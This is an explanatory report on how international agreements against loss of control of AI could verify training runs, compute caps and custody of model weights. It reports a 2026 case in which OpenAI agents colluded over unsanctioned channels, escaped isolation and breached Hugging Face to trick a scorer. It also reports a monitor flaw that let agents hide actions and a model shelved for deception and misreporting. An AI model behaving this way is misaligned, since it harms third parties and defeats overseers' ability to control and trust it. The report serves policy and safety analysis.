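# Verifying training runs and model weights in agreements against loss of control of AI

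## What lies between a chip and a working AI system, and what can be checked at each step?

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to stop anyone from building an AI system that could lead to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The proposals mostly cap the amount of computation that may go into a new AI model, and some also cap the further training of existing models. States that accept such a cap give something up, and they might do so only if they can check that their rivals have given it up too. Checking is hard because the finished product is a set of computer files, and the work of making it happens in buildings that are also used for plenty of permitted work.

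### What it means to verify a rule

In arms control, verifying a rule means gaining evidence that another party keeps it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that this usually means being able to detect violations. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of that report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent. Under those treaties, each side's inspectors visited the other's sites, and the *Summary* suggests similar visits to count chips.

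Verification ends with a finding, while punishing or stopping a violation is enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, then refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. An agreement can treat a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself. Besides detecting cheating, verification can deter it and let honest parties show that they are complying, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

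An agreement might include the rule "no training run above X FLOP". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The rule limits a quantity of arithmetic, which inspectors cannot observe directly. They can instead check a verification object, such as a chip, a data centre, a training run or a set of weights. Often they cannot access the object either, and must rely on its signature, an outward trace such as heat, power draw or network traffic.

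A satellite photograph of a large cooling plant is good evidence of a data centre but very poor evidence about X, because the chips inside may have spent the year on a forbidden training run or on answering customers' questions. No inspection can settle whether X was the right number to write into the treaty.

### From chips to a running model

The chain starts with AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers use large fleets of them for research, training and serving customers, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes the conversion by comparing each chip's rated speed on 8-bit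 numbers with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second.

New chips are the easiest part of the chain to count because so few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Even without inspectors, sales can be estimated: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate how many chips each big vendor has sold. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that a chip that goes missing after delivery is hard to find again, because from any distance it looks like other computer equipment.

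Most of the chips go into data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Large data centres are easy to spot, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but small ones can look like ordinary commercial buildings. Covert capacity means chips or data centres that a party has not declared and that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding this capacity, which would leave inspectors monitoring only the chips that owners chose to declare.

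A real example makes it easier to follow what happens on the chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and V4-Flash, a smaller one with 284 billion. For each token (a word or a piece of one), V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights and V4-Flash only 13 billion.

The first stage is pre-training, the long training on large data sets. The weights begin at arbitrary values. In the forward pass, the chips run a stretch of text through the model to predict each next token. They then work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep combining their weight corrections, so a large run needs very fast links between them. MIRI lists these links among the features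 that make such runs stand out.

A state-of-the-art training run usually lasts two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study estimates that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through the run, so that a crash loses them hours of work rather than months. This matters for an agreement because one run leaves behind many partly trained models, and someone could continue training any of them elsewhere.

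Post-training follows pre-training and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training changes the same weights, so it is training too, but it can take very little computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such step for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the original model. They also warn that such small steps can noticeably improve particular skills. Most leading companies do not publish how they divide computation between pre-training and post-training, so the split is hard to know for the strongest recent models. Post-training does not have to follow directly after pre-training or use the same kind of machine. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of the DeepSeek-V4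 models on Ascend hardware, the Chinese firm Huawei's line of AI chips.

The end product is a set of files. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that V4-Flash comes as 48 files and describes running the model on a single server with four accelerator boards. Most of the weights take up half a byte each and most of the rest one byte, so the model takes up between 142 and 284 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Custody of weights refers to who holds copies of a model's weights, where, and under what protection. DeepSeek gave up sole custody of V4-Flash's weights when it published the files. A company that sells access to its model over the internet tries to keep the files to itself.

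The last step is inference, running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active weight for each token, by the rule of thumb in Erben and colleagues. Training adds a backward pass, which takes four more. For V4-Pro, that makes about 98 billion operations per token in inference and 294 billion in training. Training and inference share most of their arithmetic and mostly use the same chips, so counting a state's chips cannot confirm its claim that they only do inference.

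At the inference step, unlike the earlier ones, outsiders can try the product themselves. Baker and colleagues think this does little to help verification, for three reasons. A public website or programming interface doesn't reveal models that a developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve a tamer version. And a model's behaviour is weak evidence of how its developer trained it.

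### How to count the computation in a run

A cap in FLOP needs a way of counting them. Erben and colleagues set out the method that they recommend to regulators:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For language models it is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Peak speed times utilisation gives the effective speed, so the total computation is the number of chips × effective speed × time.

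*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a fairly small open model, publishes all the numbers needed to calculate the model's training compute. Pre-training took about 235,000 chip-hours, or 846 million chip-seconds, on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. Each chip averaged 65.52 trillion operations a second, 21 per cent of its peak. Multiplying the chip-seconds by this rate gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The remaining phases bring the total to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, of which post-training accounts for 3.6 × 10²⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

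A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the machines, by counting six operations per active weight for each training token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6 per cent of a much more detailed calculation. If a developer discloses everything, inspectors can calculate the figure both ways and compare the results.

Without disclosure, an outsider can only roughly estimate how much arithmetic a training run used. Even if the outsider knew the number of chips and the length of the run, the usual range of utilisation would leave a factor of three between the lowest and highest estimates, and not knowing whether the chips worked with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers would widen that range by another factor of about two. The total alone also doesn't determine the size of the site, because 1,000 chips working for ten months do as much arithmetic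 as 10,000 of the same chips working for one.

### What each step leaves to see

| Object | Trace it leaves | Who can see the trace without the owner's help |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipments, company accounts | Chip makers and market analysts, until delivery |
| Data centre | Building, cooling plant, heat, power draw | Anyone with satellite images, if the site is large; the electricity supplier |
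| Pre-training run | Months of heavy power draw; dense traffic between chips | The electricity supplier sees a large load; the traffic normally stays inside |
| Post-training run | The same traces, often weaker and shorter | Almost nobody |
| Weights and checkpoints | Files in storage | Nobody, unless someone publishes or leaks them |
| Further copies of the weights | A file transfer | Almost nobody |
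| Inference | Power draw; answers to users | Users, if the product is public |

The traces get weaker from the chips to the copies of the weights, then slightly stronger at inference, which needs working chips again. The basic reason is that computing hardware is physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, a contrast drawn by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Weights are like data in this respect.

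The last column depends on observability, meaning how much an outside party can learn about an object without the owner's cooperation. Its entries would be quite different with that cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten sort search methods by whose help they require. Satellite searches require nobody's help, aerial searches require access to the airspace, and searches of electricity records require the utility's help. Measurements taken closer to the hardware reveal much more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a statistical test that can detect training from a data centre's power draw, and finds that disguising the training takes a great deal of extra computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 against the work its operator declared, but the owner has to give someone access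 to fit the sensor.

Much of the work on verification therefore tries to check training runs by checking the chips. This is easier if parties report their training runs to the other parties or to an inspectorate; a run reported this way is called a declared run. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors test the entries, for instance by recomputation, which means repeating a sample of a reported computation on trusted machines to see whether the result matches. If the entries hold up, the inspectors add up the chip-hours and check whether enough remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this last step non-trivial for most ways of classifying what chips do, and it covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Still, it gives inspectors a way to check for runs they cannot see. The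 method does not work for tracking weights, because copying a model such as V4-Flash only means copying 48 files, which uses a negligible number of chip-hours.

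## Why would an agreement against loss of control focus on training runs and weights?

Counting chips is much easier than checking what a training run did or who holds a copy of the weights, so negotiators would need a good reason to take on the harder job. The usual reason is an argument about where the danger comes from and when it begins:

1. The feared harm comes from a system's own capabilities and goals, so it can begin before the developer releases the system or finds a single customer for it.
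2. Those capabilities and goals arise in the training run.
3. The weights are the system in portable form, so whoever holds them can run it again.
4. The harm may be irreversible, so a rule that takes effect at release may come too late.

### How the argument works

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI. They note that most of the large risks from advanced AI come from people using it as an increasingly capable tool, for instance to mount cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or run a police state. They think humanity could probably survive all of these. They mainly fear a system that stops being a passive tool and becomes capable enough to take power from people permanently. They expect this of artificial superintelligence,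 meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the same contrast in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He argued that even nuclear weapons are tools, and that international security rests on the assumption that a human decides whether to use them. A superintelligent system, in his view, would be an agent pursuing its own goals. A system has a goal in this sense if it keeps finding ways to reach the same result when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

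If an AI system is itself dangerous, it could cause harm before any customer or criminal uses it. Any new system first runs in the developer's own data centre, where staff test it and put it to work. Scher and colleagues worry especially about systems that can do AI research. A developer could use one to build a better one, then repeat the process, and might have a system far beyond human ability within months or a few years without releasing anything.

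The second step depends on how developers make these systems. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from weights that training sets automatically, not from code that developers write line by line. Developers cannot tell from the weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal, so they have to test the model to find out what they have made. A training run may therefore create a dangerous system that its developers do not understand, where none existed before. Limiting training runs is also practical, according to Scher and colleagues, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

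An agreement can limit a training run only before it ends. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restricting training, post-training and inference. According to the paper, if someone has already trained a dangerous system, rules about training matter less and authorities have to control inference. That is much harder if the weights have spread, since one server can be enough to run a model that took a large cluster to train. The surest way to keep dangerous weights from spreading is never to produce them, so an agreement has reason to cover training runs as well as the custody of weights.

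The fourth step explains the urgency. Scher and colleagues doubt that regulators could treat superintelligence like most products, waiting for something to go wrong, then ordering a recall and improving the rules. They expect the hardest problems of alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend, to appear only at a level of capability where people could not recover from a failure. This step has the least evidence of the four because it is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

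An agreement's aim determines what inspectors need to check. If states mainly feared misuse, such as terrorists using a model to design a pathogen, they would regulate who gets access. They could restrict a risky model to selected users and limit the publication of weights, both of which Barnett and colleagues list as measures. According to Miotti's article in Persuasion, the United States has already used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company then disabled both. If states mainly feared an arms race, they would regulate how much computing power each side owns. A moratorium on new chips would suit that aim, though Barnett and colleagues propose it as a way to delay dangerous AI. Rival states could verify it by watching chip factories, without looking inside anyone's data centre. Neither kind of rule deals with loss of control, because a model can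 misbehave before it has any users, and two states with equal numbers of chips could each still build a system that nobody can control.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by running code and using other tools. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and was running them on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet.

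OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents communicated with one another through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

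*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that, most often, the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer. Most of them already had the answer they needed, according to OpenAI, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

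This fits the first step of the argument well. The model had no customers, no release date and no malicious user. The trouble started before the test. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during a test.

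The evidence for the second step is weaker. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. As the run went on, the agents more often probed forbidden parts of their environment and shared data with each other without permission. Training then reinforced some of the cheating, which the company says may have made the model more inclined to cheat later. But this is one company's reading of its own records, using a monitor it had improved with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour. The independent investigators could not check it because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' conduct around the attack, and nearly all their data came from a single week in July. METR treats the cause as an open question. In its proposals for future investigations, The Decoder reports, it asks whether investigators can trace such misbehaviour to particular reinforcement-learning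 runs.

The run in question was reinforcement learning, so a rule limited to pre-training would not have covered it. If OpenAI's reading is right, this gap matters when drafting an agreement.

OpenAI's response gives some idea of what a developer might do to regain control. It quarantined the weights of Internal Model 1, tightened access to model weights more generally and delayed its frontier training runs. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Stopping the agents ended the attack, but anyone with the weights could have started the same model again, which would explain the quarantine.

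The July incident doesn't directly support the fourth step, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them. The company calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major one and adds that it might be the last, a prediction the incident can't confirm.

The problem continued after the first repairs. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

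### A cancelled release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model due to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It fell short because, in internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

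OpenAI tested the model, did not like the results and kept it from the public. That seems to be what a release rule is meant to achieve, but the weights still exist. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future GPT-6 models. A base model is the result of pre-training, so OpenAI has kept the part that usually takes the most computation to make.

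There may be nothing wrong with that, since different post-training might fix the faults and throwing away the base model would waste a very expensive run. The account is also second-hand, and it leaves open whether OpenAI still uses GPT-6.1 Astra internally. But OpenAI would be in full compliance with an agreement that only banned releasing unsafe models, and inspectors would have nothing left to do. Under an agreement against loss of control, they would still need to know where the weights are, who can run them and what further training the company has planned.

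Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, according to Rai. Presumably the bar is lower for internal models, such as Internal Model 1.

### Does the danger lie in the model or in how people run it?

Weights do nothing until someone runs them, so a critic of training limits can argue that the danger depends mostly on how much inference the operator pays for, which tools the model can use and what it is allowed to do. Such a critic disputes the second step, the claim that the danger arises during training.

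Much about the July incident supports the critic. The agents ran under reduced safeguards. The ones that drove the attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning, which is inference used to work through a problem. They also worked together, which OpenAI thinks let them do much more than any one agent could have done. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting these tasks. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100, without retraining, when the model runs under the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

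One reply is that whoever holds the weights also chooses the instructions, tools and permissions. ChatGPT's safeguards are part of OpenAI's product, so a thief or a careless laboratory with a copy of the weights could leave them out, as OpenAI itself did in July. Even a large drop in the rate of misbehavior can also leave many failures. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten and better settings cut this to one in a thousand, a company that starts a million runs would still have a thousand bad ones, and the model would be just as able to break into a server in each of them. OpenAI's figure also comes from its own test, and the independent investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work.

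The second step therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training makes the danger possible, but how people run the model strongly affects whether it causes harm. A limit on training can stop developers from creating more capable models, but it does little about models that can already cause harm. Barnett and colleagues accept this and say that a halt may also need to monitor or restrict the inference of existing models if they pose a risk. OpenAI evidently saw a similar need. Its September pause covered the internal use of its frontier models as well as their training, and it resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

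### Is computation a good measure of danger?

Someone could accept that dangerous capabilities arise in training and still object to a FLOP cap, because the size of a training run is a poor guide to the capabilities it produces. This objection also concerns the second step, or more precisely how treaty drafters use it.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The size needed also falls every year, because better algorithms and data let smaller runs achieve more. They therefore propose a cap on the size of training runs that is low enough to have ruled out some existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, and a ban on some kinds of research into better algorithms. They would also let the parties change the cap later.

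The July incident is a small example of the problem. OpenAI describes Internal Model 1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models that took part in the attack, yet Greenblatt attributes only roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol. The comparison is rough, because Sol's share would also be small if OpenAI had been running fewer copies of it. But if the two models did behave so differently, the difference probably came from the content of their training, and a cap on total computation could not have distinguished between them.

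Despite this objection, training runs are still the right focus for an agreement, but the cap it sets would be an educated guess. A cap would make it less likely that someone trains an uncontrollable system, though nobody can currently work out how much less likely. States would have to decide whether that reduction in risk is worth the trouble of verifying the cap.

### Would current methods lead to uncontrollable systems at all?

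Some researchers do not expect today's methods to produce a system that people could not control, which calls both the first and fourth steps into question. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That share is remarkably high for any technology, but most of those researchers apparently thought the chance was lower.

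A doubter can read the July incident as a fairly ordinary failure and conclude that the lesson is to switch on monitors that read agents' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were only trying to complete their task, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". According to Greenblatt, the investigators rarely saw signs that agents meant to deceive humans. OpenAI identifies one of the main causes as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and researchers have known about that for at least a decade. The agents did not conspire very effectively either. They got in each other's way, and some looked at the message board and declined to take part. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but had not switched them on for this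 test. It says that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The observation about motives barely weakens the first step, because the argument never depended on malice. Scher and colleagues think extinction could be a side effect of a powerful system pursuing goals that take no account of human survival. An agent that broke into another company's servers to get a test score is a mild case of the same thing, because it acted against its developer's intentions and nobody had told it to break in.

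The observation about monitors is stronger because it concerns the fourth step. If developers can reliably watch and stop their systems, the harm is reversible and there is time to act after something goes wrong. The evidence for reliable monitoring is mixed. The Straits Times reported that a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Nobody has tested a monitor on a system much more capable than its makers, which is the kind of system the fourth step concerns.

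The premise therefore depends on a judgement about probabilities. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, given that societies strictly regulate nuclear power because of far smaller risks. They admit that their agreement would have real drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and of the American lead in the field. A government that put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand might accept the rest of the argument and still decline to sign.

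They also point out that a halt would reduce misuse and other dangers, so states could support it without believing in the risk of loss of control. That would make a coalition easier to build, but its members might disagree about inspections. A state that mainly worries about terrorists has little reason to let foreign inspectors examine its own unreleased models, or to insist on examining anyone else's.

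## What do the pause and training-limit proposals prohibit?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked governments to impose the pause if companies would not agree to one quickly. No major developer paused. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a developer learns how powerful a model is only after training it.

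Treaty drafts soon replaced the comparison with a numerical limit. Under a draft that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in late 2023, states would ban training above an agreed amount of computation. Most later proposals keep such a limit, but they differ on how low it should be, what else to restrict, who should be in charge and when the limit should end.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed draft is the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It sorts new training runs by size:

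| Size of the run | Rule | A run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval | The extra training step for Tülu 405B, about 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | EngGPT2, 5.7 × 10²² |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for post-training | Ban | A major retraining of an older model |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴; Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

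The draft counts reinforcement learning as training. Developers must count either the operations they performed or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower a run's reported compute by using less precise numbers.

The limit on training compute is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit, and Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. They would rather limit a model's capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training the model.

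Models that already exist stay legal. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, which no treaty could recall. The draft therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, which would stop large modifications but allow small ones. The post-training of Tülu 405B, for example, falls well below the reporting threshold, even though its base model used far more training compute than the ban allows. This is a gap because small modifications can noticeably improve particular skills, but closing it would mean monitoring hobbyists and university groups.

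The draft's second main threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster of chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The threshold is meant to keep undeclared clusters too slow for a forbidden run. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

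The same arithmetic is less reassuring for post-training. At 40 per cent utilisation, an unmonitored cluster would reach the 10²³ limit in about six months, and an operator willing to wait could then illegally continue past it. Scher and colleagues describe illegally large training on unmonitored hardware as infeasibly slow, which seems right for pre-training but optimistic for post-training. Linking several small clusters would be faster. The draft also forbids this, but inspectors would have to find the clusters before they could enforce the ban.

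### Handing over checkpoints and stopping a run

Training runs in the middle range are legal but face the strictest requirements. Before starting one, a state must submit all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP to the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and give it supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site and check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before the run begins, and either can demand changes.

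Once the run starts, the state must give the Technical Body any checkpoints it requests, as well as the finished model. The Technical Body can test them at its own sites or in monitored data centres. Other states may receive a summary of the results, but they get the model only if its owner allows it. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can order a pause to that run or to a whole class of runs, which lasts until it considers it safe to continue.

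The checkpoint duty would let outsiders test a model before its training ends. That would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI found signs of misbehaviour in the records of a training run only after the attack. But the duty gives no direct evidence about forbidden runs, since a state that hides a run will not hand over its checkpoints. It also means that one more party holds the weights. Inspectors may not carry data out of the training facility, so the checkpoints would have to be sent another way. The draft leaves the monitoring details to an annex.

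A state can block a training run before it starts more easily than it can stop one already under way. The United States and China form an Executive Council, and each can veto any decision of the Technical Body. On a literal reading, China could block an American run before it started by withholding its inspector's signature, but the United States could veto an order to pause the same run a month later. A state would be most tempted to use this veto when a run was producing impressive results, which may also be when a pause matters most. The drafters could fix this by requiring both inspectors to renew their approval at each checkpoint.

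*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same FLOP limits but gives these decisions to a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. Most decisions need only a majority, so no single state could block a decision against its own training run. Under *Article IV*, a developer may go ahead with a run if the new international agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. The agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation.

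MIRI's November version instead passes that information to the US and Chinese governments, so that each can do its own checking. This is probably an advantage, since two rivals that distrust each other would likely distrust an international agency too. The drawback is that every company with a medium-sized run must let a foreign rival's government learn about it.

### Research, permitted uses and enforcement

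MIRI's draft also restricts research, so that better algorithms do not undermine the cap. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each topic as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could continue work on controlled topics under supervision. Research for a particular application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

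The restrictions on research intrude on ordinary scientific life more than any other part of the agreement. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. They think it could be enforced because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Their main precedent is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. It is still unsettled whether that rule violates the right to free speech. The Supreme Court might have decided the question after a magazine tried to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

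Ordinary use of AI would continue. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, provided inspectors could confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work. Owners would have to switch off chips that inspectors could not check. The Technical Body could also allow exceptions, including very large training runs, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

If a state broke the rules, the Executive Council could demand closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises members to sabotage or bomb facilities that are developing superintelligence, including those of states that never signed. An inspector's false alarm could therefore lead to an air strike rather than the diplomatic argument it would cause under most arms control treaties.

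### What other plans would restrict

Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for a halt. They judged how far each plan depends on particular technical measures, such as tracking chips or securing weights, and which of these measures help to restrict training, post-training or inference. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, would use national laws and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Developers would need licences based on the amount of computation they use and would have to justify the safety of their systems. The plan would also forbid some capabilities, such as self-improvement, in systems of any size. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would build limits on computation into chips. Developers would also face greater legal liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Both plans mainly restrict what developers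 may create, so their limits apply mostly to training.

In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call Last-minute Wake-up, leaders act only after AI has become very capable and done serious harm. Limits on new training would still be the core of the plan, but governments might also have to control the post-training and inference of existing models. If those models had spread widely enough, governments might even need to monitor personal computers. Waiting therefore makes an agreement more intrusive and harder to verify. The moratorium on new chips restricts training and inference only indirectly, by leaving less hardware for both.

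The remaining plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, sets no agreed limit on training. States would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looked destabilising. They would still need to know what their rivals were training, but would have to find out through espionage.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, prefers to slow development rather than stop it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. They had asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The group offers four domestic options:

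- **A temporary pause.** Companies would spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies would spend, for example, at least 70 per cent on customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results they publish.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
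- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below a set level, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The minimum shares leave about 5 per cent of a company's computing for private development, which is still a lot at a large company. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 of them for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation and complete a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 150 times MIRI's limit. But because a rule about shares covers all of a company's computing, the company could not get around it by splitting one big run into several small ones.

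Auditors enforcing these shares would have to distinguish work for customers from work for the company itself, even when both consist of inference. The publication rule avoids a similar dispute over what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its competitors. The group prefers the risk limit, if governments can implement it well, but the limit depends on assessors' judgement about something that has never happened. The group also admits that 1 per cent a month is an enormously high risk. Its example assumes that full-speed development would bring a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that the rule would reduce this to about 40 per cent.

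*AI 2040: Plan A* calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants to spread progress that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did. Companies would publish the architectures and methods they use in frontier training, but data centres that serve customers would stay private.

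| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What would stay free | Who would decide | How the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Work on weaker systems | Developers or, failing that, governments | After at least six months |
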